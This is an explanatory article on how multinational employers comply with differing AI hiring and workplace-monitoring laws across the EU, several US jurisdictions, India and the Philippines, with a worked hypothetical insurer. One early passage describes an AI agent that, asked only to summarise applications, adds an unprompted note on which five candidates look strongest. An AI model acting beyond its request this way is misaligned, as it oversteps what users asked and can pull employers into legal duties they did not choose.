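# How multinational employers handle AI rules that differ across their workforces

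## The rules employers face and the three ways to respond

Multinational employers often use the same software to sort job applicants, assign work and judge performance in every country where they operate, but the laws on such software differ widely. The European Union regulates it in detail, several American states and cities require specific notices or tests, and much of Asia relies on general employment and data-protection law. An employer with staff in all these places can follow the strictest rule everywhere, run the software differently in each place, or shift work to places with laxer rules.

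An imaginary employer has 40,000 staff who process insurance claims and answer customers' calls, with 6,000 in Germany, 3,000 in New York City, 1,000 in Colorado, 18,000 in India and 12,000 in the Philippines. It uses one system, bought from an outside vendor, to rank all job applicants and assign tasks to existing staff.

### What the software does

This is an HR AI system, meaning software that uses statistical or machine-learning models to screen, rank, monitor, schedule or evaluate applicants or workers. The ranking part scores each application by comparing it with the job description and the records of people the firm has hired. A recruiter sees the applications listed from highest score to lowest. If past hiring favoured one group, the model can learn to favour it too. The task-assignment part estimates how long each employee will need for a given claim and passes the claim to whoever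 should finish it soonest.

An AI agent goes further by carrying out multi-step tasks itself, using tools such as email, calendars and databases. It can write to the ten applicants at the top of the list, book their interviews and record the rejections of everyone else. Recruiters can also get access to agents without the HR department deciding to buy them. According to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a commentary on the recruiting industry, OpenAI switched on its Dots agents by default for business customers in early December 2026.

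Legal obligations depend largely on whether the software only presents information or also judges people. Colorado's new statute, for example, exempts a tool that only summarises or organises material for a human reader, but covers the same tool once it produces a ranking or recommendation that influences the outcome. An agent can cross that line in the middle of a job, as when a recruiter asks for a summary of forty applications and the agent adds, unprompted, a note on which five look strongest.

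### What the main rules require in December 2026

Germany has the most legal rules. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers employees' data as well as customers'. An employer needs a lawful basis for each use of personal data, such as necessity for the employment contract, or a legitimate interest that the worker's own interests do not override. It may not reuse data for a purpose incompatible with the original one, so it cannot simply use door-badge records kept for security to score performance. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as automatically rejecting a job applicant. These decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. The person must also have safeguards, such as the chance to have a human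 review the decision.

A decision can fall under Article 22 even if a human signs off on it. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score already counts as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. That case concerned a loan applicant, not a worker, but the reasoning seems to apply to a recruiter who looks only at the top of an automatically ranked list. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making the contract exception easier to use, so a firm that relies on it should check the current wording. Article 88 lets each member state add more specific rules on employees' data, by statute or collective agreement, so a system that complies in Ireland may need changes for Germany.

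The EU AI Act regulates AI systems rather than data. It distinguishes providers, which supply AI systems, from deployers, which use them. An employer is normally a deployer, even when it buys a finished product. HRM Asia's *New research highlights three fast-moving global HR trends* (2026) reports that Ireland's draft implementing bill treats employers as deployers even when they buy off-the-shelf HR technology. An employer that modifies a system or puts its own brand on it can become a provider, with much heavier duties.

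Since February 2025 the Act has banned AI that infers workers' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. It also classes most hiring and worker-management software as high-risk, which brings heavier duties. This category includes software that allocates tasks according to a person's behaviour or traits, so both parts of the example firm's system probably qualify. Deployers of high-risk systems must use them as instructed, have a competent person oversee them, monitor how they perform and tell workers about them. These duties start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than first planned. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system already on the EU market before that date is subject to these duties only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards.

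A works council is an elected body of employees with legal rights to be informed and consulted and, in Germany, to withhold agreement on some matters. Under Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer whose staff have elected a council needs its agreement before introducing technical equipment capable of monitoring behaviour or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. Since 2021 the employer must also inform the council about planned uses of AI. Informing a works council usually leads to a period of consultation, according to Ius Laboris' *Managing the Machine*, a survey of 29 member firms in an international alliance of employment lawyers. Even non-binding guidelines on AI can require the council's agreement, so a German subsidiary cannot always adopt a head-office AI policy without it, however protective the policy is.

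New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers only automated tools used in hiring and promotion decisions. An employer may not use a tool to make or substantially assist these decisions unless an independent auditor has carried out a bias audit within the past year. The audit compares how the tool scores or selects different groups, mainly through the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If the tool advances 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, but the employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

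Colorado's law covers more of everyday recruiting. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It replaced a 2024 act that would have imposed a duty of care and detailed impact assessments, according to the law firm Seyfarth's *Colorado Enacts Artificial Intelligence Replacement Law* (2026). The new law covers any tool whose output is more than a trivial factor in a decision about hiring, pay or dismissal and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. The employer must give notice before using the tool. If the decision goes against the person, the employer has 30 days to describe in plain language the decision and the tool's part in it. The person can then have factual errors in the data corrected and, as far as is commercially reasonable, obtain a fresh review by a trained human with authority to overrule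 the result. Employers must keep records for three years. The law covers the example firm's ranking of applicants. It excludes routine scheduling and workflow management, so it probably doesn't cover the firm's task assignment unless the assignments affect pay or promotion.

Colorado's attorney general adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026, and one affects any firm whose safeguard is that a recruiter makes the final choice. As Staney describes it, the rule presumes that a score influenced the decision if the decision-maker saw it before or while deciding. An employer can rebut this with evidence that the recruiter independently examined substantial other information and had the time, expertise and authority to do so. Evidence that the firm has sometimes decided against the tool also helps. If the presumption stands, the employer has 15 days to answer a request for more information, 10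 days to confirm a request for human review and 45 days to finish the review, in which AI may not assist.

Enforcement of these duties is limited. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and firms generally get 60 days to fix a violation. A court order in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI has also paused enforcement for now. Rejected applicants can still sue under older discrimination law, and the act voids contract clauses that pass on an employer's or vendor's liability for its own discrimination.

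The example firm has no office in Illinois or California but would be subject to their rules if it recruited there. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating in hiring, promotion or dismissal, or that uses postcodes as a stand-in for a protected characteristic. It has also required them since then to tell workers and applicants when they use AI for such decisions. California's civil-rights regulations, in force since October 2025, apply discrimination law to automated tools and require employers to keep related records for four years.

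From 1 January 2027, California's privacy regulations add notice and access duties, along with either a right to opt out of the automated decision or an appeal to a human. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a column for the privacy profession, compares them with Colorado's rules, which have a very different threshold. California's regulations apply only where the output substantially replaces human decision-making, so they don't cover a tool if the recruiter understands its score, weighs it against other information and has the power to change the result. In Colorado, the same review only gives the employer evidence to rebut coverage. California also waives the opt-out and appeal for a tool used solely to assess a candidate's ability to do the job in a hiring decision, if the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

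Three quarters of the example firm's staff work under far fewer specific rules. At the end of 2025, neither India nor the Philippines had a statute specifically on AI in hiring or management. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, whose duties the government is phasing in, lets employers process data for employment purposes without consent. The Philippines' Data Privacy Act of 2012 gives people the right to learn about automated processing when it is the sole basis for a decision that significantly affects them.

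Ius Laboris' member firms in Hong Kong, Singapore, Malaysia and New Zealand all describe general employment and data-protection law supplemented by voluntary guidance, a common pattern in the region. The Hong Kong lawyers add that regulators' checklists are becoming the baseline employers are expected to meet. Very little of the law in these places specifically covers how employers should handle ranking systems.

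### Three responses

An employer that chooses one standard everywhere applies the strictest rule it faces to its whole workforce, even where no law requires it. When firms find it worthwhile to apply EU rules globally, those rules spread beyond the EU, which is known as the Brussels effect. Ius Laboris' British firm expects some organisations to adopt the AI Act as an internal global standard, as happened with data protection, and lawyers elsewhere in Europe and the Middle East suggest that some employers already follow EU-style safeguards. These are practitioners' impressions, not counts of what employers do.

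The approach works best where obeying the stricter rule also satisfies the other. A notice that meets California's long list of contents would probably satisfy Colorado's shorter one. New York City's audit and the GDPR do not fit together this way, because the audit needs applicants' sex and their race or ethnicity, while the GDPR treats ethnic origin as a special category of data that firms may process only under narrow conditions. The amended AI Act has widened the legal basis for using such data to detect bias, but Orrick notes that the use must be strictly necessary, that firms must first consider non-sensitive or synthetic data, and that nothing obliges them to look for bias. A firm that extended the New York audit to every German applicant to meet a high global standard would have to justify collecting data that it otherwise has good reason not to collect.

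Using separate versions means running the system with different features, settings or safeguards in different places. The differences can range from an extra notice for New York candidates and a review form for Colorado candidates, with the ranking itself unchanged, to a feature missing in one country. The firm has to track which version applies to each worker and keep one group's data out of the tools it uses on another. In the EU, an employer that alters the system heavily enough for its German staff may also become a provider of the system rather than a deployer.

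Moving work means shifting jobs, applicants, decisions or contracts to another place because its rules are laxer. This motive is part of the definition, but it is hard to observe. Firms move claims processing from Munich to Manila mainly for the wages, and a company that also avoids a works council by doing so may not have considered the council. A firm can also move work without moving jobs. It might have managers abroad make decisions about staff who stay where they are, or advertise a remote post everywhere except Colorado.

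Firms combine these responses. The employer in the example could require human review of rejections everywhere, commission the bias audit only for New York City, and still place its next thousand claims handlers in India.

### One feature under each response

Suppose the vendor offers a new module that records every keystroke, counts active minutes and gives each claims handler a daily productivity score. The task-assignment software then uses that score.

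Even in its basic form, the module faces legal problems in Germany. The Federal Labour Court ruled in 2017 that an employer could not use evidence from a keylogger it had secretly installed on an employee's computer without a concrete suspicion of serious wrongdoing. Open and limited recording might be lawful, but the firm would need a legal basis under the GDPR and the works council's agreement. If the vendor also inferred stress from typing rhythm, the module would fall under the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat the way a person types as biometric data.

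New York State is much more permissive. Since 2022, it has required employers to give new hires written notice of electronic monitoring and obtain their acknowledgement. Senate Bill 26-189 imposes duties once the productivity score influences a Colorado worker's pay, promotion or dismissal, but it does not regulate the recording itself. In India and the Philippines, general data-protection law applies.

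Under one standard everywhere, the firm would either refuse the module or run it for all 40,000 staff in whatever form the German works council accepts, perhaps as weekly totals per team with no individual scores. The 34,000 people outside Germany would have a protection that their own laws mostly do not give them. The firm would have only one configuration to maintain and no risk of a German handler's keystrokes appearing in a Manila report. But it would give up individual scores for 30,000 people in India and the Philippines for the sake of 6,000 in Germany, and some clients may insist on close monitoring of outsourced work. If the module still recorded anything, the firm would still have to give its New York staff notice.

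With separate versions, the module would be off in Germany, on in New York with signed notices, and on in Colorado with the score either not used for pay or promotion or accompanied by Colorado's notices, explanations and reviews. India and the Philippines would get the full product. This option fits the law most closely on paper, but problems arise when supervision or data crosses borders. A German team leader may supervise people in Manila and see their scores, or the vendor may train its task-assignment model on Philippine typing data and then apply it to Germans who were never recorded.

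Moving work would leave the module as the vendor built it but change which workers are subject to it. The firm might close a German claims team of 400 and reopen it in Manila. It might instead turn the German handlers into self-employed contractors, who often fall outside employment-protection law, but the GDPR would still apply because, as Ius Laboris notes, it also protects contractors. Moving work is the harshest of the responses for the workers, and a firm would rarely choose it over a keystroke counter alone. It becomes more tempting as the combined burden of rules on ranking, monitoring and dismissal grows.

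Moving work to another country does not always change which law applies to it. Each law's territorial scope determines which people, employers or systems it covers. Colorado's statute covers job applicants who live in the state, so a firm that does business there is still subject to the statute when a recruiter in Bangalore rejects one of them.

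## Working out which law covers which worker

A list of the countries where a firm has staff is a poor guide to the laws it must follow. Depending on the law, coverage may turn on where the worker or applicant is, where the employer has an establishment, where the job is, or where somebody uses the software's output. A single job application can meet several of these tests at once.

### The tests in the legal texts

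Article 3 of the GDPR has two main tests for whether the regulation applies. The first covers any processing of personal data in the context of the activities of an establishment in the EU. The establishment can belong to the controller, which decides why and how to use the data (normally the employer), or to a processor, which handles data on the controller's behalf (here the vendor). One employee with a stable role can be enough to count as an establishment. The second test covers organisations outside the EU that process data about people in the EU in order to offer them goods or services, or to monitor their behaviour there.

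The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's national data-protection regulators, applies the GDPR's territorial tests to each processing activity rather than to the company as a whole (*Guidelines 3/2018 on the territorial scope of the GDPR*, 2019). The same firm can therefore be subject to the GDPR for one use of data but not for another. In an example from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2019), an Australian company that runs a central HR function for its group could be subject to the GDPR for its European colleagues' data but not for its Australian employees' data.

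Neither test depends on where the server is. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that an employer also can't take processing out of the GDPR by handing it to a vendor outside the EU. The server's location does matter for the GDPR's separate rules on sending data abroad, which apply only if the GDPR already covers the processing.

Article 2 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act covers deployers established or located in the EU. It also covers providers and deployers in other countries if their system's output "is used in the Union", a phrase the Act doesn't define. The law firm Faegre Drinker advises American companies to check their position if their outputs are "intended for use in the EU", which is narrower and follows the Act's preamble. The difference would matter if an American company used AI to rank candidates for a post in Bangalore, and a manager in Munich later filled a vacancy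 from that ranking. The output would then have been used in the EU, although the company never intended it to be.

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces New York City's Local Law 144, says in its official FAQ that an employer needs a bias audit if the job is at an office in the city at least part of the time, or if the job is fully remote but the employer associates it with an office in the city. The law also covers employment agencies located in the city. Employers owe individual notice only to candidates and employees who live in the city, so a New Jersey resident applying for a job in Manhattan is assessed with an audited tool but has no right to the notice.

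The department's final rules of April 2023 also limit the law to cases where the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. A firm whose recruiters treat the score as a minor factor among several can be outside the law even when the job is in Manhattan.

Colorado's test is the least settled. Senate Bill 26-189 protects "consumers", a term that covers Colorado residents in their private lives, "an employee", a job applicant who lives in Colorado, and any individual whose access to, eligibility for or opportunity in Colorado is at stake in a decision by someone doing business there. A deployer is anyone doing business in Colorado who uses a covered tool. The statute does not define doing business and, as Zweifel-Keegan notes, sets no minimum size, so it also applies to small firms and nonprofits.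 Insurers are partly exempt, but not for decisions about their own staff.

Lawyers disagree about whether the statute covers people who live outside Colorado. According to the employment law firm Littler, it doesn't apply to applicants and employees who aren't Colorado residents. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, reads it as covering non-residents whom a business evaluates for an opportunity in Colorado. In the National Law Review's *Colorado's New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026), Ogletree Deakins warns national employers that central recruiting for Colorado jobs brings out-of-state applicants under the law. The text favours the broader reading, since the last category applies to "any individual" and has no residence condition.

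The wording could support an even wider reading. The words "an employee" come before a comma with no mention of residence, so taken literally they would cover a claims handler in Manila because the employer also does business in Denver. The phrase "in Colorado" might qualify only "opportunity", which would leave "access to" and "eligibility for" without a geographical limit. A court is unlikely to go that far, since American courts generally presume that a state's statute does not govern events wholly outside the state. The August 2026 draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) defines many terms but not "consumer" or "employee".

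California's privacy regulations protect the state's residents, including job applicants and employees, but only against certain businesses. A business is covered if it has more than roughly $28 million in annual revenue (Zweifel-Keegan's figure), handles the personal information of 100,000 or more consumers or households, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. California's civil-rights rules can protect a worker in another state if the unlawful conduct took place in California or a decision-maker there approved it. Illinois's act applies to a firm that has at least one employee in the state for 20 weeks of the year, so one remote worker can be enough. New York State requires employers with a place of business in the state to give notice of monitoring. In Germany, the works council's rights attach to the establishment, meaning the office or site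 whose staff elected it, and apply even if the manager and the server are abroad.

India's data-protection act covers processing inside India, and processing elsewhere only in connection with offering goods or services to people in India. The Philippine act applies to firms with an office or equipment in the country, but for data lawfully collected from residents of other countries, it requires only that firms keep the data secure. India has a similar exemption for work done there on foreigners' data under contract for a foreign company. Both countries have large outsourcing industries, and under these exemptions foreign applicants depend on their own countries' laws for much of their protection.

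### From a list of systems to a list of people

The employer first needs a list of its AI systems, including features inside other products, such as a match score in the recruiting database, and AI agents that individual teams have started using. It then records which decisions each system influences. The example firm's ranking tool influences hiring. Its task-assignment tool influences who handles which claim. If managers look at completed claims when they set bonuses, the tool also influences pay, which would probably bring it under Colorado's law.

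For each decision, the firm then needs facts about the people affected:

- where the person lives, on the date of the decision
- where the person does or would do the work
- which office the employer associates with the job
- which company in the group is the employer
- where the people who run the system or act on its output are

Recruiting databases usually record the applicant's address and often the office. They seldom record who acted on a score or where that person was, and the EU tests can depend on those details.

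The next step is to apply every test to every decision and record the results, including any overlaps. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job at the example firm's Manhattan office. Of these, 650 live in New York City, 310 live in New Jersey or elsewhere in the region, and 40 live in Colorado and would be willing to move. The firm needs a current bias audit before it scores any of them. It must give the city's notice to the 650 New York City residents. It must give Colorado's notice to the 40 Colorado residents, even though the job is in New York, and Colorado's explanation to those it rejects based on the score. It owes neither notice to the other 310.

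### One ranking tool and four applicants

The example firm's vendor runs the ranking tool on a server in Virginia, and a recruiter in Manila reviews the lists for all countries. Four people each apply for a job in their own city with the firm's local subsidiary, and the recruiter rejects all four mainly because of their scores. The table assumes that the decisions are made after 1 January 2027 and that nobody in Germany is involved in the three decisions about applicants elsewhere.

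| Applicant | Laws that apply | Why | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | GDPR; works council's rights over selection guidelines; AI Act deployer duties from 2 December 2027 | The German subsidiary is an establishment in the EU and is recruiting for itself. The ranking helps decide who works in Berlin. | Nothing about the server or the recruiter. Moving either would only raise new questions about sending data abroad. |
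| New York City | Local Law 144: audit, published summary and notice | The job is at an office in the city, and the applicant lives there. The score outweighs everything else. | If the applicant lived in Newark, the audit duty would remain but the notice duty would not. If the score were a minor factor, neither would apply. |
| Denver | Senate Bill 26-189: notice, explanation, correction and human review | The applicant lives in Colorado, the job is there, and the firm does business there. | Little. The law would still apply if the post were in New York, because the applicant lives in Colorado. |
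| Bangalore | India's data-protection act, as its duties start | The Indian subsidiary collects the application in India. | If a team in Berlin ran the ranking, the GDPR would apply too, and so would the AI Act from December 2027. |

Ordinary discrimination law applies alongside these rules, and the American applicants could sue under it. The recruiter's presence in Manila adds very few obligations, because all four applications come from residents of other countries and the Philippine exemption covers them. Virginia's consumer privacy act excludes people acting as employees or job applicants, so having the server in Virginia adds no obligations under that act.

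The AI Act covers the vendor as a provider, wherever its offices are, because it supplies a system to an employer in the EU. If the vendor does business in Colorado, it must also give the employer documentation, including the tool's known limitations and instructions for human review.

The Berlin applicant is clearly covered only because a German subsidiary is doing the hiring. If the firm had no company in the EU and wanted someone to work from home in Berlin for its Philippine subsidiary, the first GDPR test would not be met unless that arrangement itself created an establishment in the EU. The second test would be doubtful, because it is hard to describe recruiting as offering the applicant a service, or scoring one CV as monitoring. The AI Act might still apply, on the argument that the firm had used the ranking to fill a job in the EU. No court has decided such a case.

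### Remote workers, contractors and managers abroad

With remote work, an employee's home and the office the job is tied to can fall under different laws. Suppose a claims handler moves from Brooklyn to Denver and does the same job entirely from home. The employer still associates the job with its New York office, so a tool that screens the handler for promotion still needs the city's bias audit. The city's notice duty ends with the move because it depends on residence, and Colorado's law starts to apply. If payroll records the new address and the HR system doesn't, the firm will keep sending the handler a notice that no law requires and fail to send the one that Colorado requires.

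Moves within the EU change less. A Berlin employee who settles in Lisbon keeps the protection of the GDPR and the AI Act, but different national rules may apply. Under the EU's rules on employment contracts, workers generally keep the mandatory protections of the country where they habitually work, even during a temporary stay elsewhere. After a permanent move, the firm would need to check Portugal's rules on employee data.

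It is harder to tell which law covers an employee from outside the EU who works there temporarily. According to the privacy law blog Inside Privacy, the employee's presence in the EU is not enough to make the GDPR apply, because the data processing must take place in the context of what the employee does there. Paying the employee doesn't make it apply either. Thomson Reuters reports that, under the EDPB's guidance, salary payments and other HR management by a company outside the EU don't count as offering a service to staff who live there.

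Monitoring is different because the second GDPR test explicitly covers it. If a handler from Bangalore works from Lisbon for three months with the vendor's keystroke counter running, the firm is recording behaviour that takes place in the EU. The GDPR would probably cover the handler's productivity score but not the payslip. The test has no minimum stay. A firm that lets staff work abroad for short periods could switch off the counter for anyone who logs in from the EU, if it knows where they are.

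When a job is open to applicants anywhere, the firm can't predict which laws will cover them until they apply. Every applicant who lives in Colorado has rights under that state's law. If the successful candidate could choose to live in Colorado, someone might argue that all applicants are competing for an opportunity there, though no court has accepted or rejected that argument. New York City's Local Law 144 is easier to apply because it depends on which office the job is associated with. An employer that associates the job with its Manila office doesn't need the audit required by the law, even if half the applicants live in Queens. The employer should choose the office before advertising the job and record its reasons, because a choice made after a complaint would look like an attempt to escape the law.

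Only some of these laws cover contractors. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes access to self-employment as well as employment, so it covers a tool that selects freelance claims assessors in Munich. EU states also had until 2 December 2026 to implement the directive on platform work, which protects people who find work through a digital labour platform. It covers work done in the EU, wherever the platform is established, and some of its limits on automated management extend to the self-employed. Colorado's law covers only jobs that create or may create an employer–employee relationship, so Littler reads it as leaving out independent contractors. But the statute uses the definition of an employee in the state's wage law, which depends on how much control the company really has. A handler who works fixed shifts on the firm's software, under a team leader, may be an employee whatever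 the contract says.

When an office in the EU supervises staff elsewhere, EU law can extend to people who have never been to Europe. In *European Data Protection Board provides welcoming guidance on the territorial scope of the GDPR*, the law firm Stibbe asks whether the GDPR covers a Korean employee of an American company whose data is handled by the HR department in London, at a time when Britain was an EU member. The answer depends on the London office's role in the processing, because the first GDPR test does not require the person to be in the EU, according to A&L Goodbody's *EDPB publishes draft Guidelines on territorial scope of the GDPR*.

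Suppose five team leaders in Berlin each use the system's scores to rate 60 handlers in Manila. The GDPR covers those 300 handlers' ratings because rating them is part of the German office's work. Each handler could ask for a copy of their data, and the firm would need a lawful basis for the scoring. Only Philippine law would cover the other 11,700 Philippine staff, whose managers are in Manila. From December 2027, the German subsidiary would also be a deployer under the AI Act when its team leaders use the scores, because Article 2 covers deployers in the EU wherever the workers are. Many firms would not expect this, and an inventory that records only where the workers are will not show it.

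In the opposite case, a manager in Manila rates handlers in Berlin. The German subsidiary remains the handlers' employer and a controller of their data, and its works council keeps its rights over monitoring software. The Philippine exemption applies to the manager's side of the work.

### How a wrong answer comes to light

People outside the company can spot some mistakes. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish a summary of the audit, so a rejected candidate, a journalist or a city inspector can check the careers page of a firm with a large Manhattan office and see that the summary is missing. A Colorado applicant who receives a rejection without an explanation may learn that another employer sent one, and complain to the attorney general.

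The firm would probably get the usual 60 days to fix an honest error about where an applicant lived. It can lose that period if it knowingly or repeatedly broke the law, and the 60-day provision expires in January 2030. A firm that received one notice about its remote applicants and changed nothing would have a much weaker case for getting the 60 days.

Access requests expose a different kind of mistake. Under the GDPR, people can ask an employer for their data and, where a decision is fully automated, for meaningful information about the logic involved. The employer normally has a month to reply. If one of the 300 handlers in Manila sends a request to the German subsidiary, and the subsidiary replies that the GDPR doesn't apply to staff in Asia, the handler can take the reply to the data-protection authority in Berlin. Works councils can find the same mistakes when they ask who can see a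 dashboard and learn that managers in a country nobody had mentioned have access.

Notices from vendors can also reveal a system missing from the firm's list. From January 2027, developers that market tools for hiring and similar decisions must send documentation and notices of material updates to the Colorado employers that use them. In a discrimination case, the claimant's lawyers may ask for the tool's logs, which record whom it scored and when, and compare them with the firm's account of where it used the tool.

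Applying a law to workers it doesn't cover is usually less harmful than failing to apply one that does. A firm that sends Colorado's notice to applicants in Ohio has done little more than add unnecessary text to a web page. The exception is a duty that requires new data, such as New York's audit. A firm that wrongly extended that audit to Berlin applicants would create a GDPR problem.

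## Choosing between one standard and separate versions

An employer that knows which laws cover which workers can check whether one set of rules would satisfy all of those laws. Sometimes no single set would, and the employer has to run separate versions regardless of cost. Otherwise, it can compare the yearly cost of a second version with what it would save by using laxer rules where the law allows them.

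### Whether a strictest rule exists

Only some laws can be ranked from lax to strict. The legal scholar Jens Frankenreiter, in *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022), calls two laws nested if anything that complies with the first also complies with the second, but not the reverse. The first law is then stricter, and a firm that follows it everywhere breaks neither. An employer can test whether two laws are nested by imagining that both apply to the same decision about one worker and asking whether each would allow it.

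An employer can easily extend one jurisdiction's ban to places whose laws have no rule on the subject. New York, Colorado, India and the Philippines don't require employers to infer workers' emotions, so the example firm can follow the AI Act's ban for all 40,000 staff and comply everywhere.

Many laws are stricter than one another on different points. A firm can comply with all of them at once, but only by combining the strictest requirements among them. Colorado allows 45 days for a human review, longer than the GDPR's usual one month, but only Colorado explicitly bars AI from helping. A global standard for reviews would combine the GDPR's deadline with Colorado's ban on AI and its 10-day confirmation.

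Frankenreiter also allows that laws may conflict so much that no practice satisfies all of them. The rules on consent come close to this. Argento, Appenteng and colleagues report in *Developing a Global Data Protection Framework for Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*, a guide from the law firm Littler, that employers in South Korea need separate consents to use personal data, to use certain sensitive data, to disclose data to a third party and to send it abroad. Authorities in the EU generally regard an employee's consent as invalid, because someone who depends on the employer for a living can't freely refuse. A firm that used its Korean consent form in Germany would still need another legal basis there, and the form would wrongly suggest to German staff that they could say no.

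Conflicts between AI rules tend to arise when one law requires something that another restricts. A firm can obey any number of bans by avoiding everything they cover, but if one jurisdiction requires it to record a fact and another forbids recording it, no single policy satisfies both.

The AI Act also allows worker protections to differ within the EU. Article 2(11), in the amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets member states keep or introduce rules that protect workers better, and allow collective agreements that do the same. A firm that wants to apply the strictest European rule to everyone may therefore have to use a clause negotiated with a single German works council.

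### New York's audit and Europe's limits on race data

New York City's bias audit needs data on sex and on race or ethnicity. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of data on race or ethnicity unless an exception applies. It doesn't cover sex, so an employer could compare results for men and women throughout the EU on an ordinary legal basis.

Most of the exceptions fit race data badly. Explicit consent must be freely given, and Argento and colleagues note that authorities sometimes extend their doubts about employees' free choice to applicants. The exception for employment-law duties covers only duties under EU or member-state law or a collective agreement, so it does not cover a New York City ordinance. The exception for a substantial public interest also needs a basis in EU or member-state law.

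In 2007 France's Constitutional Council ruled that studies measuring diversity and discrimination could use objective data but could not rest on ethnic origin or race. The ruling covered research studies, not software testing, but it makes French employers very cautious about any form that asks for ethnicity.

New York's law does not require ethnicity data from Europe. The firm can audit the tool on its American applicants, publish the summary and use the same tool in Berlin without recording anyone's ethnicity. The conflict arises only if the firm adopts the audit as its global standard or head office wants to know whether the tool treats German applicants fairly. American results are a poor guide to fairness in Germany because the federal categories used in the city's audit rules count people of Middle Eastern and North African descent as White. An applicant of Turkish descent would fall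 into the same group as most other Germans.

Since the summer of 2026 European employers have had a clearer way to find out. The AI Act originally let only the providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to look for bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved this exception into a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI. The preamble explains that the actions of deployers can also cause bias. A deployer may now process sensitive data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination. It must also meet all these conditions:

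- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job
- technical limits prevent reuse, and the firm applies strong security such as pseudonymisation
- only authorised people have access, under confidentiality obligations and with documentation
- the firm does not pass the data to other parties or let them see it
- the firm deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first
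- the firm's records explain why it needed this data and why other data would not have been enough

The Commission's original proposal would have loosened the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) objected in their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), and the adopted text kept the stricter wording. The digital-rights network EDRi still calls the new exception a "worrying derogation" in *AI Omnibus deal*, though it accepts that detecting bias matters.

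Article 4a still leaves problems for an employer that wants to run New York's audit in Europe. It permits testing for bias but doesn't require it, so the employer can't cite a legal duty to justify collecting the data and must show that collecting it is strictly necessary. Applicants can also decline to provide the data, and those who provide it may differ from those who don't.

The ban on access by other parties is hard to apply because New York requires an independent auditor and the vendor usually holds the scores. A contractor that handles the data only on the employer's instructions might not count as another party, but the article doesn't define the term. An employer relying on this reading would want that restriction in its contracts with the auditor and the vendor, and would do better to ask its data-protection authority first.

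Deletion makes repeated audits harder. New York requires a new audit every year, whereas a German employer that found and corrected a bias in March would have to delete the ethnicity data and collect new data from later applicants. If an applicant sued two years later, the firm might have only summary figures to show the court.

All the GDPR's conditions also still apply under the exception, as the EDPB and EDPS point out, and data-protection authorities are the main supervisors. In France, the constitutional ruling adds further doubt. EU regulations normally take precedence over national law, but the first employer to record French applicants' ethnicity under Article 4a would probably have to argue that precedence in court.

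The firm can test for some kinds of bias without knowing any real applicant's origin by writing pairs of CVs that are identical except for the name, running them through the ranking tool and comparing the scores. Researchers have long used this method to study human recruiters. It fits Article 4a's preference for synthetic data and would be lawful in most places. It would show whether the tool gives lower scores to applicants called Yılmaz, but would miss bias that works through schools, postcodes or gaps in employment unless the firm varied those as well. It also could not replace the New York audit, which normally relies on real results. The example firm would therefore compare results by sex everywhere, run the paired CVs everywhere, and collect data on race only in the United States.

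### Duties to keep records and duties to delete them

Colorado requires firms to keep records for at least three years, and California requires at least four. These minimums conflict with the GDPR, which requires firms to delete personal data once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they collected it. German employers commonly delete rejected applicants' files after about six months, because applicants have two months to raise a discrimination claim and then three months to sue.

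Neither four years nor six months works as a global standard. If the example firm kept everyone's records for four years, it would hold German applicants' data long after its reason for keeping them had gone. If it deleted everyone's after six months, it would break Colorado's law, and California's if it recruited there. From December 2027, the AI Act will also require deployers of high-risk systems to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. The German practice of deleting records six months after a rejection would meet this minimum, because the tool creates the log earlier, when it scores the application.

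A firm can easily give each record a deletion date based on the laws that cover the person, but this is harder when two laws cover the same record. If a firm's Berlin office handles recruitment for its Denver team, for example, both the GDPR and Colorado's law apply. Colorado's law requires the firm to keep the records for three years, but the GDPR allows firms to keep personal data to meet a legal obligation only if that obligation comes from EU or member-state law. The firm would instead have to argue that it has a legitimate interest in obeying Colorado's law, and that this outweighs the applicants' interest in deletion.

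That argument is stronger if the firm keeps less information. It could keep the score, the notice, the reasons for the decision and the result of any review, and delete interview recordings and personal messages. It could also let only the people who answer complaints see the records. Applicants may benefit too, since the records would help them challenge the decision.

### Why one standard can be cheaper

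Where the laws allow a single standard, firms sometimes adopt it because treating people differently is expensive. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, who coined the term Brussels effect, made this idea well known. As Frankenreiter summarises Bradford's theory, the EU can set standards for the rest of the world when five conditions hold:

- its market is large
- its regulators have the capacity to write and enforce detailed rules
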